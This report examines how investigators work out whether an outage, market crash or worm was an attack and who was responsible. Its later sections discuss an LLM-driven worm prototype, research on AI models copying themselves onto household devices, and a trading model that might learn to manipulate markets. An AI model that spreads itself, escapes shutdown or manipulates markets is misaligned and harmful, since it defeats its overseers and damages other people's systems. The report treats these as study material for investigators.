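Spain lost 355 megawatts of generation in Granada at 12:32:57, then 727 in Badajoz at 12:33:16, then 928 across five provinces a second later. The plants were all connected to a grid whose voltage was rising, though a saboteur with access to several of them might have produced much the same sequence. The computers that crashed in July 2024 had likewise all received the same update. When distant machines fail together, investigators should look for something the machines have in common before assuming that somebody coordinated the failures.

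Coincidences mislead people because anyone investigating a failure also finds unrelated oddities. Cloudflare's status page failed within the same few hours, which almost anyone would have thought significant. The Illinois login, by contrast, was five months old. In months of logs from almost any organisation, an investigator will find a strange address or a login at an unlikely hour, and the longer the period searched, the weaker each finding is as evidence of an attack.

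Missing records are suspicious too, because attackers delete them. In 2003, the failed alarms left the control room without warnings, as a saboteur would have wanted. In Spain, some companies had no central store of logs, and others left out records the committee wanted. When ENTSO-E published its factual report in October 2025, it still couldn't explain some of the first losses of generation, partly because plant operators said they lacked the data, The Sun reports. These gaps all had ordinary explanations, but they also limit what investigators can conclude about an attack, since an intruder may have passed through a system that kept no useful records.

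News of other attacks affected how people read the evidence. Stuxnet was still recent in 2011, officials had Volt Typhoon in mind in 2024, and Cloudflare's engineers were thinking of the Aisuru botnet. Considering such news is reasonable because an active attacker makes another attack more likely, but it doesn't clarify an ambiguous log entry. After the agent incidents of 2026, engineers will probably suspect AI agents in the same way.

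### Ruling out an attack and finding the cause

In most of these cases, somebody could report that there was no sign of an attack well before anyone could fully explain the failure.

| Outage | What undermined the suspicion | Time to report no sign of attack | Time to explain the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | No trace of saboteurs; failed alarm software | About 3 months | 7½ months |
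| Illinois pump, 2011 | Site visit and logs; later, the contractor's account | 13 days from the state's report | Login: 20 days from the state's report; pump: unexplained when the federal team reported |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | The company knew it had sent a faulty update | Same day | 18 days |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | No intrusion found in logs; later, the voltage analysis | 1 day for the grid operator; 7 weeks for the wider industry | Almost 11 months |
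| Cloudflare, 2025 | The oversized file | About 2 hours | About 2 hours |

The times for 2003 and for Spain's wider industry are publication dates, so investigators may have known sooner.

"No sign of attack" can rest on very different evidence. At Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, engineers found a fault that could produce the outage by itself, so there was no need to suppose an attacker. Red Eléctrica had only looked for traces of an intruder and found none, which is weaker evidence and depends on how good the logs are and how far back the search goes. With their seven-day limit, the Spanish teams might have missed a patient intruder's original break-in, though they should still have seen any commands the intruder used to cause the blackout. The judge waited for the technical reports and closed the case on 12 January 2026, according to Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout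 case* (2026), more than eight months after Red Eléctrica's first statement.

Someone deciding on an emergency halt would usually have to rely on the early, weaker finding. The two phone calls, one of which was never made, suggest that this finding can be improved quickly by contacting the person who owns the account or has just changed the system. That person can often explain a strange event in minutes, and an investigator can then check the explanation against the records. This should also work for AI agents if somebody knows who the operator is.

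Finding a fault doesn't always settle whether an AI was responsible. If an AI agent had changed the permissions on Cloudflare's database, the file would have grown and the network would have failed in the same way. Investigators would also have to find out who made the change and why.

### How often outages are attacks

These five cases can't show how often a suspicion of attack is wrong, because they were included for having turned out to be faults. Mistaken suspicions also get into the news when they are dramatic or embarrassing. While officials were dismissing the Illinois story, they were also investigating an intrusion at a water utility in South Houston, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs*. The Illinois case was therefore not a good reason to conclude that hackers don't get into water systems.

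Responders can also mistake an attack for a fault. They might have treated OpenAI's server outage of July 2026 as a routine failure if they hadn't found signs of a break-in the next day. To measure how often first suspicions are right, researchers would need a large set of outages in which someone recorded the suspicion before anyone knew the cause.

ENISA's *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (2025) explains that European telecom companies must report significant incidents to their national authorities, which send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to figures quoted by Tech Monitor, 412 of the 637 incidents in the four years to 2019 (about 65 percent) were system failures. Human error accounted for 19 percent, natural phenomena such as storms for 11 percent and malicious actions for 4 percent. Security Affairs' *ENISA provides data related to major telecom security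 incidents in 2021* reports that the malicious share was again 4 percent in 2020 and rose to 8 percent in 2021. System failures were still the most common cause in 2024.

So before looking at any evidence, an investigator of a large European telecom outage should put the chance of an attack at about one in twenty. That figure is less useful elsewhere because the reports cover only the more serious incidents in one industry. They mostly concern interruptions of service, so they contain little about theft that doesn't disrupt service. An outage that already looks strange to experienced engineers may be more likely than average to be an attack, but these figures don't show how much more likely.

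The shares also depend on whether incidents or lost hours are counted. According to ENISA, human error caused 26 percent of incidents in 2020 but 41 percent of the hours of service that users lost. None of the four categories fits an AI agent that takes down a network while trying to finish a job. A company might well report such an incident as a system failure or a human error, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often agents cause incidents.

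## The 2010 Flash Crash and other market disruptions

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in under five minutes, with no news to account for it, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Investigators came to different conclusions about the cause of this Flash Crash, even though they had unusually detailed records. An exchange's computers record the orders and trades that pass through them, which ought to make a market disruption easier to explain than a blackout. None of the trading programs involved was an AI agent in today's sense, but they acted faster than people could follow, and investigators had to work out which of them mattered and whether anybody had meant to do harm.

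### The afternoon of 6 May

Staff of two American regulators, the SEC for shares and the CFTC for futures, completed a joint report on 30 September 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote much of it in *The Flash Crash* (2017). Bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous, and by the afternoon buyers were hard to find. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. Reuters identified the company about a week later as Waddell & Reed. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

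The program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in that minute, it would try to sell 900, and if 20,000 had, it would try to sell 1,800. This rule works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May the program finished selling in about twenty minutes. The regulators noted that the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using methods that also took account of price and time.

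Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade many times a second and rarely hold anything for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought the falling contracts in Chicago and sold the matching shares or funds in New York, which spread the fall to the stock market. The high-frequency traders then sold what they had bought, largely to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The regulators compared this to passing a hot potato. The rapid trading also raised the volume, which allowed the fund company's program to sell faster.

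By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's system then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It does this when a run of stop orders, which are instructions to trade automatically once the price reaches a set level, would move the price more than six index points. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades were made. An auction then set a new price, as it does at the start of each trading day. Prices steadied from 2:45:33 and soon began to rise.

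Many individual shares kept falling. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, cite Accenture, which traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 at 2:50. One-cent trades were possible because dealers had posted placeholder prices they never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

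### Rival explanations

On the day of the crash, the regulators said only that they were reviewing unusual trading (SEC, 2010). Twelve days later, the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) warned that more data might substantially change its findings. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that the regulators then thought the fall in futures might have resulted from the turmoil rather than triggered it. It also reported that Waddell & Reed denied its trades had disrupted the market.

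By the end of September, the regulators had attributed the crash to the large sale, made in an already fragile market. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, accepted that account but concluded there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected the next day. It said the fund company had made less than 5 percent of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and had sold more than half of its order while prices were rising. CME had an interest in defending its market and a customer, but if the order was enough to cause a crash, as the regulators argued, it's odd that the market recovered while the same program was still selling.

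The 5 percent figure is less persuasive, because it counts every sale, including contracts that fast traders sold to each other several times. A seller can make up a small share of the volume and still sell far more than the middlemen can absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues looked at who was left holding the contracts and found that, in the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more than other long-term investors bought. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 between them, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The fund company alone sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45.

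Kirilenko and colleagues cited a June 2010 survey in which over 80 percent of American retail financial advisers blamed computer systems and high-frequency trading for the crash. To test that suspicion, they sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by their behaviour over the three days before the crash and picked out the 16 most active middlemen. They found that the second-by-second relationship between these accounts' holdings and the price was the same during the crash as on the earlier days.

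So these firms probably didn't start the crash by changing how they traded, but their usual trading could still have made it worse. Just before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts while the price dropped sharply. The study isn't fully independent support for the regulators, because all four authors had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors and the joint report drew on an early version of their analysis.

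### A suspect five years later

British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who ran a one-man trading firm, at his home in London on 21 April 2015. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. It said he had "contributed" to the conditions behind the Flash Crash.

The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes a program, used by Sarao, that placed four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the best available price and moved them whenever the market came near. On 6 May it ran continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time. Its orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the E-mini during that time, and it changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. Sarao withdrew them a minute before the steepest fall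 began but kept placing and cancelling other large orders by hand until about 2:45.

The evidence of Sarao's intent was strong. In 2009 he had emailed his broker for help programming a "cancel if close function", which would withdraw an order if the market got near it. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and, according to the CFTC, admitted the allegations in its complaint. But his guilty plea is much better evidence of what he intended than of what his orders did to the market, because he couldn't see from his own screen how other traders' programs were responding.

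Aldrich and colleagues tried to measure the effect of sell orders like Sarao's. They used records from 34 days of the orders waiting at the ten best prices on each side of the market, and compared changes in the balance between sell and buy orders with the price movement over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at the price levels Sarao typically used were associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of 1 percent). Over two minutes, the effect was still no more than about 0.02 basis points, whereas the E-mini fell about 500 basis points during the crash.

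These tests measure the short-term response to new orders. Sarao's orders stayed in the market for more than two hours, so the tests could have missed a slower effect. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some programs might have been watching those distant orders and pulled out of the market because of them. But according to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao used the program on at least 442 days, and the Flash Crash happened on only one of them. Aldrich and colleagues add that even if the crash wouldn't have happened without Sarao, no one, including him, could have foreseen it.

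The investigators were also looking at different evidence, which explains some of the disagreement.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Trades by account (Kirilenko and colleagues) | Who bought and sold each contract, to the second | Orders that never led to a trade, including over 99 percent of those from Sarao's program |
| Waiting orders (Aldrich and colleagues) | Every change at the ten best prices, to the millisecond | Who placed the orders |
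| Sarao's orders and emails (CFTC) | What he placed, cancelled and asked programmers to build | What everyone else would have done without him |

Anyone working from the trade records alone would barely have noticed the spoofing. Hagens Berman, a law firm that represented a whistleblower, says its client's tip prompted the cases against Sarao. The firm has an interest in saying so, but a tip would explain how such an old case came to light. The evidence in the table doesn't include the code of the other trading programs active that day, so nobody can rerun them to see why they stopped buying.

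### Three meanings of "the cause"

Lawyers call something a but-for cause if the harm wouldn't have happened without it, and a crash can have several. The nervous market and the shortage of buyers were preconditions. Sarao's orders may have been another, if they made other traders less willing to buy. The fund company's sale is the best candidate for the trigger. Trading among fast firms amplified the crash by raising the volume that the selling program used to set its pace. Arbitrageurs also amplified it by spreading the fall to New York.

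Removing any one of these might have prevented the crash or kept it small, so people can name different ones as "the cause" without contradicting each other. Their choice depends on what they want to do about it. A regulator who writes trading rules will care about the amplifiers, since they will still be there next time. A prosecutor needs somebody who broke the law, which rules out the fund company because its sale was legal.

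An AI trading agent could be a precondition for a crash, its trigger or an amplifier of it. If twenty firms' agents all stop buying at once because they learned from similar data, each has behaved as its operator wanted, but together they have amplified the effect of somebody else's sale on prices. It would be misleading to say that "an AI caused the crash", and halting one firm's agent would hardly help.

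### Why some cases were quick

Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, lost over $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. It told the public the same day that it had a technology problem. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the full explanation. A technician had copied new software to only seven of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting switched Power Peg on again. Knight had since moved the part of the code that counted completed purchases and sales, so Power Peg kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

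Knight's staff could see a huge position building up, but it was in an account that collected trades from several sources, and they couldn't quickly tell which source was responsible. The best clue was a set of 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", which an internal system had sent to staff starting at 8:01 that morning. Nobody acted on them before trading began or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards. At one point, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made things worse because those servers then started using Power Peg too.

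On 2 May 2022, share prices in several countries fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup said that evening that one of its traders had made an error. According to the two British regulators that later fined the bank, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, creating an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to a program that sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

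Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped 16 basis points and climbed back, with no obvious news to explain it. Five government bodies studied records of individual firms' trades and published a joint report nine months later. They found no single cause, but described a thinning supply of orders and a large role for high-speed trading firms.

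| Event | Time until the public knew which firm was involved | Time until the official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Fund company: about a week; Sarao: almost five years | Almost 5 months, and still disputed |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Same day | 14½ months |
| US Treasury market, 2014 | No single firm to name | 9 months, without a single cause |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Same day | 2 years |

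An exchange knows which member firm sent each order, and the firm's own records show what it was trying to do. Comparing the two made the mistakes at Knight and Citigroup obvious: Knight's 212 orders had become millions, and Citigroup's $58 million had become $444 billion. The official findings took much longer because regulators also had to decide what rules the firms had broken. In the Flash Crash, the fund company's name also came out quickly, but that didn't settle the cause because the company had meant to sell 75,000 contracts and did. For an AI agent, investigators can compare the operator's instructions with the agent's actions. This should work quickly when the agent has plainly gone beyond its instructions, but it will be much less useful when several agents follow reasonable instructions and their combined actions cause the harm.

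### Pauses that ignore the cause

Exchanges don't wait to find out why prices moved before they stop trading. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far. In 2010 the American market-wide breaker required a fall of at least 10 percent. The main indexes didn't quite reach that on 6 May, and under the rules then, a 10 percent fall after 2:30 p.m. wouldn't have halted trading anyway.

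Regulators have since tightened the thresholds. Trading in all American shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13 percent. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m., but a 20 percent fall at any time ends trading for the day. Individual shares also have price bands, which for most large companies are 5 percent above and below the average price of the last five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

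All these rules depend only on price, so they work the same way for a typing error, a pandemic or a rogue program. The market-wide breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to Covid-19. On 3 June 2024, trading in about 40 shares paused because the company that calculates the price bands had published faulty ones. Short pauses can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, trading paused nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds because trading in the underlying shares kept stopping and starting.

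Even with millisecond records, it can be hard to tell whether an emergency halt worked. CME Group credits the five-second pause with the recovery from the Flash Crash, but this isn't certain. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders in New York normally responded to a price change in Chicago within seven or eight milliseconds. They could find no such response for about the first eight minutes after the pause, and the normal pattern returned only at around 2:55. They also found that reports of trades in the main S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later during the crash. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the system began labelling those reports as late, which may have reassured traders that the strange prices were just old. Prices recovered after both the pause and the labelling. Aldrich and colleagues call their explanation about the late labels preliminary, and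 think the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery.

A firm can also limit something more specific than price. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its system with those entering it. Such a control could have stopped Power Peg early without any information about the eighth server. An AI company can similarly count an agent's actions, but there is no equivalent of a share price for setting a threshold across AI systems as a whole.

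### AI agents in the trading records

Since 2018, European Union rules have required investment firms to identify, in their report on each trade, the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that carried it out. A supervisor can use this to pick out one program's trades after a crash, but can't tell from it whether the program contains an AI model or what it was reacting to.

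The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered AI trading in April 2025. It worried that many firms might rely on similar models and all sell at once, and that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely. That October, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a report on how authorities can monitor the use of AI in finance. Both bodies addressed the risk in general and did not set out a procedure for showing that an AI caused a particular disruption.

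The Bank's second worry would be difficult to investigate with the methods used on Sarao. His emails showed he wanted orders that would disappear when the market came near. If a model learned to do the same because the tactic made money, there might be no such email, and the operator could truthfully deny having asked for it. Investigators would need a copy of the model as it was that day and the data it received. They could then change the data, for instance by removing the traders who could be fooled, and see whether the model still placed orders it was going to cancel.

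## Worms that spread further than their authors intended

A worm's author writes its rules and starts it but doesn't choose each victim. The program copies itself to machines the author may never have heard of. Worms are therefore the closest older case of software doing harm that its author didn't choose. Even worms built to do useful work could be hard to control. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) recounts that researchers at Xerox built such worms between 1979 and 1981 and lost control of some during tests.

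### Morris's one-in-seven rule

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet from a computer at MIT. He wanted it to spread widely without drawing attention, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's judgment on his appeal. Many copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so Morris included a check for an existing copy. But an administrator could have protected a machine by making it falsely report that it already had one. To get round this, Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported a copy.

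Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, studied reconstructions of the code and described the rule a little differently. Each new copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check, and a copy that skipped it would never shut down to make way for others. Copies due to shut down kept guessing passwords for a while first, which added to the load.

Morris badly underestimated how often copies would arrive at the same machine, so making one in seven permanent was too many. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, lists a computer in Chicago that logged more than 225 attempted infections in seven and a half hours. If every attempt had succeeded, about 32 of the copies would have been permanent. A machine at the University of Utah that normally had fewer than ten programs waiting to run soon had about 100. Morris had expected routine shutdowns every week or two to clear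 the worm out, but the copies built up much faster than that.

The overload looked like an ordinary fault. When Purdue's machines were too busy to display his email, Spafford blamed a recurring hardware problem and asked for a restart. He read a colleague's warning about the worm 48 minutes later.

Programmers at Berkeley published the first steps for stopping the worm by 5 a.m., and Purdue published a simpler method that evening, before the public knew who was responsible. Both fixes had to travel over the network that the worm was clogging, and some sites had disconnected to protect themselves, so the instructions couldn't reach them. A friend of Morris's had posted a warning with brief instructions at 3:34 a.m., but it took more than 24 hours to get through. An emergency halt creates the same problem if it cuts the connection that people need for repairs.

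### What the code showed about Morris

Morris's identity came out when another friend rang The New York Times anonymously and accidentally referred to him by his initials, RTM, according to the FBI's *The Morris Worm*. By 9:30 p.m. on 4 November, about two days after the release, the reporter was telling Spafford that he had identified the worm's author. FBI agents later confirmed that it was Morris through interviews and his own files.

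Until then, the code was the main evidence of the author's intent. Spafford saw that it didn't destroy files or send stolen information anywhere. Its author had disguised the text inside it, evidently to slow down analysis. The check for existing copies suggested that the author had misunderstood how the worm would spread, since someone who didn't care about overloading machines would have had less reason to include it. Spafford also guessed that the one-in-seven rule was meant to defeat fake answers. The appeal court agreed with him on both points.

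About once in every fifteen infections, the worm was supposed to send a message to a computer at Berkeley, but a programming mistake prevented this. Spafford couldn't tell whether the author had planned to monitor the worm from there or wanted to throw suspicion on Berkeley. In his later paper, he concluded that nobody could work out the real motive from the code alone. He also noted that comments in Morris's original files, missing from the reconstructed versions, hinted at something more sinister.

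A Cornell commission had those files, along with telephone records and interviews, although Morris declined to talk to it. According to *a nice summary of the Cornell report* (comer, 1989), the commission decided that he probably meant the worm to spread widely but found no evidence that he meant it to multiply uncontrollably. It accused him of "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences. The commission couldn't confirm the widely repeated figure of 6,000 infected computers, though it was sure the total was in the thousands.

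A jury convicted Morris under a law against intentionally accessing certain computers without authorisation and thereby causing at least $1,000 of losses. He argued on appeal that prosecutors also had to prove he intended the losses. The Second Circuit disagreed, largely because Congress had reworded the law in 1986. The 1984 version had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while the new version put "intentionally" before the access only. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

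Congress later distinguished between kinds of damage by intent. A manual from the US Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section lists the maximum sentences for a first offence. They are ten years for intentional damage, five for reckless damage after intentional access, and one if the access was intentional but the damage was neither intentional nor reckless. These categories fit autonomous AI action poorly, because if an agent breaks into a network that its operator never mentioned, the operator may not have intended even the access.

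### Slammer's ten minutes

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began spreading just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, one infected machine becomes more than 130 in a minute. The worm reached over 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The analysts' first announcement, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (NANOG, 2003), put the number of victims at 75,000 or more.

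Slammer did its damage by flooding networks with traffic, which disrupted cash machines and an emergency dispatch centre near Seattle. Moore, Paxson and colleagues concluded in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it had spread too quickly for people to respond effectively. Network operators then blocked the type of message it used, which they could do without knowing who had written the worm.

Nobody has found Slammer's author. Nicholas Weaver, one of the analysts, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased infected machines' hard drives, so destroying them was probably not the aim. But Slammer did not check for existing copies of itself and had no other limit on its growth. The author may have wanted to disrupt the internet, or may not have thought about traffic. The program was only 376 bytes long, which left analysts very little to interpret. It also drew on demonstration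 code that the security researcher David Litchfield had presented the previous year, so any resemblance to his work was not evidence that he had released the worm.

### Stuxnet's target and its other victims

The Stuxnet worm occasionally changed the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant while hiding the change from the operators. Centrifuges of that type often broke anyway, so for months the attack looked like faulty equipment. International inspectors noticed around the start of 2010 that staff were removing unusually many centrifuges, but a Belarusian security firm didn't discover the worm until June, about a year after the first known infections.

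The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet by late September 2010, roughly 40 percent of them outside Iran. Nearly all of the infected computers had nothing to do with the intended target. The worm's damaging code ran only if it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, and by that November analysts had matched the arrangement to uranium enrichment. This inference about the target is much firmer than any in the Morris case, because the program checked for the target before doing damage.

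It's less clear whether Stuxnet's authors wanted it to travel so far. The code had an expiry date in June 2012 and a limit on how many computers each infected USB stick could pass it to, so somebody had tried to contain it. Yet a version released in early 2010 had more ways to spread. In June 2012, David Sanger of The New York Times reported, citing officials, that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet and that a programming error had let it escape from the Natanz plant. Each copy kept a record of the machines it had passed through, and Symantec used these records to trace infections to five organisations in Iran. That suggests the worm was spreading among outside companies on its way to the plant, which doesn't fit easily with Sanger's account of an escape, though both may have happened. Neither government has officially admitted responsibility, and the case against them relies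 on Sanger's sources as well as the code.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry broke out on 12 May 2017. It locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries, demanded a ransom and disrupted hospitals across England. The United States publicly blamed North Korea seven months later, on 19 December.

WannaCry tried internet addresses at random, so its author could hardly have been surprised that it spread worldwide. Researchers argued about whether somebody had released it too soon. The criminals had no reliable way to match payments to victims, and they collected very little money for such a large outbreak. The worm also tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered the address on the afternoon the outbreak began to track infections, and found out only later that this had stopped the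 spread. These features are consistent with an unfinished program that escaped from testing, but also with a badly made one that somebody released on purpose.

NotPetya began on 27 June 2017 with an infected update to Ukrainian tax software. The worm disabled computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, among others, and the White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid couldn't get their files back, so analysts concluded that its real purpose was destruction. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018.

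NotPetya spread through the networks of organisations it had already entered, not by trying random internet addresses, so it could move from an office in Ukraine to a head office on another continent. ESET, a Slovak security company, thought the attackers had underestimated how far it would spread. Craig Williams of Cisco's Talos research group thought they were warning foreign companies not to do business in Ukraine. The code fits both views. The attack started from tax software used in Ukraine, which shows that Ukraine was the main target, but the attackers must have known that multinational companies used the software too. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", which is true whether or not the attackers wanted to hit the shipping company Maersk.

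### A worm in a software library, and worms in laboratories

In mid-September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library from which programmers download JavaScript code. It stole access keys from developers' machines and used them to publish infected versions of other packages those developers maintained. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported more than 500 affected packages. A second wave followed that November.

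Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thought an AI model had probably helped write the worm, partly because the code contained emojis and a particular style of comment. Even if a model did help write it, the worm followed fixed steps once it was running, so shutting down every AI model would not have stopped it. The same is true of all the worms described so far.

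By June 2026, researchers had built a worm that uses a language model to choose how to proceed on each new network, so it doesn't depend on one weakness picked in advance. The model runs on machines the worm controls. *Savarankiškai „mąstantis“ virusas* (Lrytas, 2026) attributes the worm to the University of Toronto and a group called CleverHans. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* (Mogensen, 2026) describes it as a prototype meant to help people prepare. *You can't patch your way out of it* (Page, 2026) reports that outside experts disagreed about how worried to be.

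Anthropic has tested whether AI models could keep copying themselves onto cheap household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that models small enough to run on these devices could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expected small ones to catch up by about the end of 2026. They estimated that the number of infected devices might take days to double. At that rate, responders would have far more time than they had with Slammer, but they would have no central place from which to shut the worm down.

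Both projects were laboratory demonstrations. They make it more plausible that an AI-driven worm could cause a future outbreak, but they are not evidence that one caused any particular incident.

### Dissecting a program that contains a model

Investigators can still take apart a captured AI-driven worm, and they may find its standing instructions in plain language. Those instructions could be better evidence of intent than anything Spafford had. An instruction to attack one company would be about as revealing as Stuxnet's condition for running. Investigators may also find an expiry date or a list of forbidden targets.

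The model itself is much harder to interpret, because nobody can read through its billions of numbers and work out what it will do on a particular network. Its behaviour also depends on what it encounters there. When analysts reconstructed Morris's worm, they could see every action it was able to take. With a model, investigators would have to run a copy many times under similar conditions and count how often it repeated the harmful action. If it attacked a hospital in 3 of 100 runs, that would show the attack could happen without a specific order, but not whether the author had foreseen it.

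Spafford's reasoning about growth limits would also be less reliable. The model might stop spreading the worm because it treated the task as complete, even if the code set no limit, or it might fail to follow a limit that the code did set. An investigator who found a limit could fairly conclude that the author wanted one, but finding none would reveal little about whether the author wanted a worldwide outbreak.

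The older worms were also easier to stop because their code didn't change. Every copy of WannaCry that could reach Hutchins's address stopped, and Purdue's method worked against any copy of Morris's worm. A worm that uses an AI model to choose another route may get past a fix that stopped it elsewhere. Responders would then have to disconnect each infected machine or shut down the model running on it.

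## How cyber attacks are attributed and how long it takes

Governments took more than seven months each time to name those they held responsible for the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Investigators have to combine several kinds of evidence, some of which take much longer to collect than others. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides the work into three levels. Technical analysts find out how the attackers got into the network and what they did there. Operational analysts add information from outside the network and develop competing explanations. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next, because each relies less on technical evidence and more on judgement.

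### From traces to a public statement

Investigators usually start with indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack. Anthropic's critics wanted to see these after the 2025 espionage campaign. An indicator may be an internet address that attackers have used before, or a hash, a short code calculated from a file and used to identify exact copies of it. It may also be a pattern, such as repeated emails in a certain style to junior staff, followed by unauthorised connections to other computers.

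Attackers often reuse servers and programs to save effort, so either can link one break-in to another. If they rented a server, the hosting company may have registration records, but a hijacked server belongs to another victim. Widely available tools are poor evidence because anyone could be using them, but rare code is much better. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet and a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared modules that weren't widely available.

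Attackers' habits can also help identify them. The US intelligence community's *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018) treats habitual methods as the most important indicator because habits are harder to change than tools. When the United States indicted five Chinese military hackers in 2014, prosecutors pointed out that the group's system stopped checking for instructions at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. The security company Kaspersky suspected that native Spanish speakers had written a spying program called Careto, partly because its code contained Spanish slang. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language are both easy to fake. Mistakes can reveal more, as when a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous forgot to turn on the service that hid his internet address before joining a chat system that the FBI had compromised.

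The target suggests a motive. Stolen card numbers point to criminals, and stolen military plans point to an intelligence agency. The damage is harder to interpret. A small power cut, for example, could be a warning, a failed attempt at something bigger or an accident caused by intruders who were only looking around.

Human and signals intelligence can then connect the attack to an organisation. In the Moonlight Maze case of the late 1990s, intruders broke into the Pentagon, NASA and other American institutions. Investigators used informants and intercepted communications as well as logs, and checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for recently installed communications equipment. They attributed the break-ins to Russia with reasonable certainty. Private companies can't usually do this, though CrowdStrike once traced a hacker's username to a man whose online photo album had a folder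 called "office", and the pictures in it helped to identify a Chinese military building in Shanghai.

Finally, officials decide what to publish. In 2012 Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, described a destructive attack on Saudi Arabia's state oil company and mentioned Iran's cyber activities a few paragraphs later, without explicitly connecting them. The 2014 indictment gave far more detail about the victims, the stolen data and the accused officers. Rid and Buchanan argue that such detail makes an accusation more credible, even though the indictment contained little forensic evidence.

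### Days from discovery to official blame

The table counts from the day an attack came to light to a formal attribution by the American or British government.

| Attack | Came to light | Official attribution | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014: North Korea | 25 |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 19 December 2017: North Korea | 221 |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018: Russian military | 233 |
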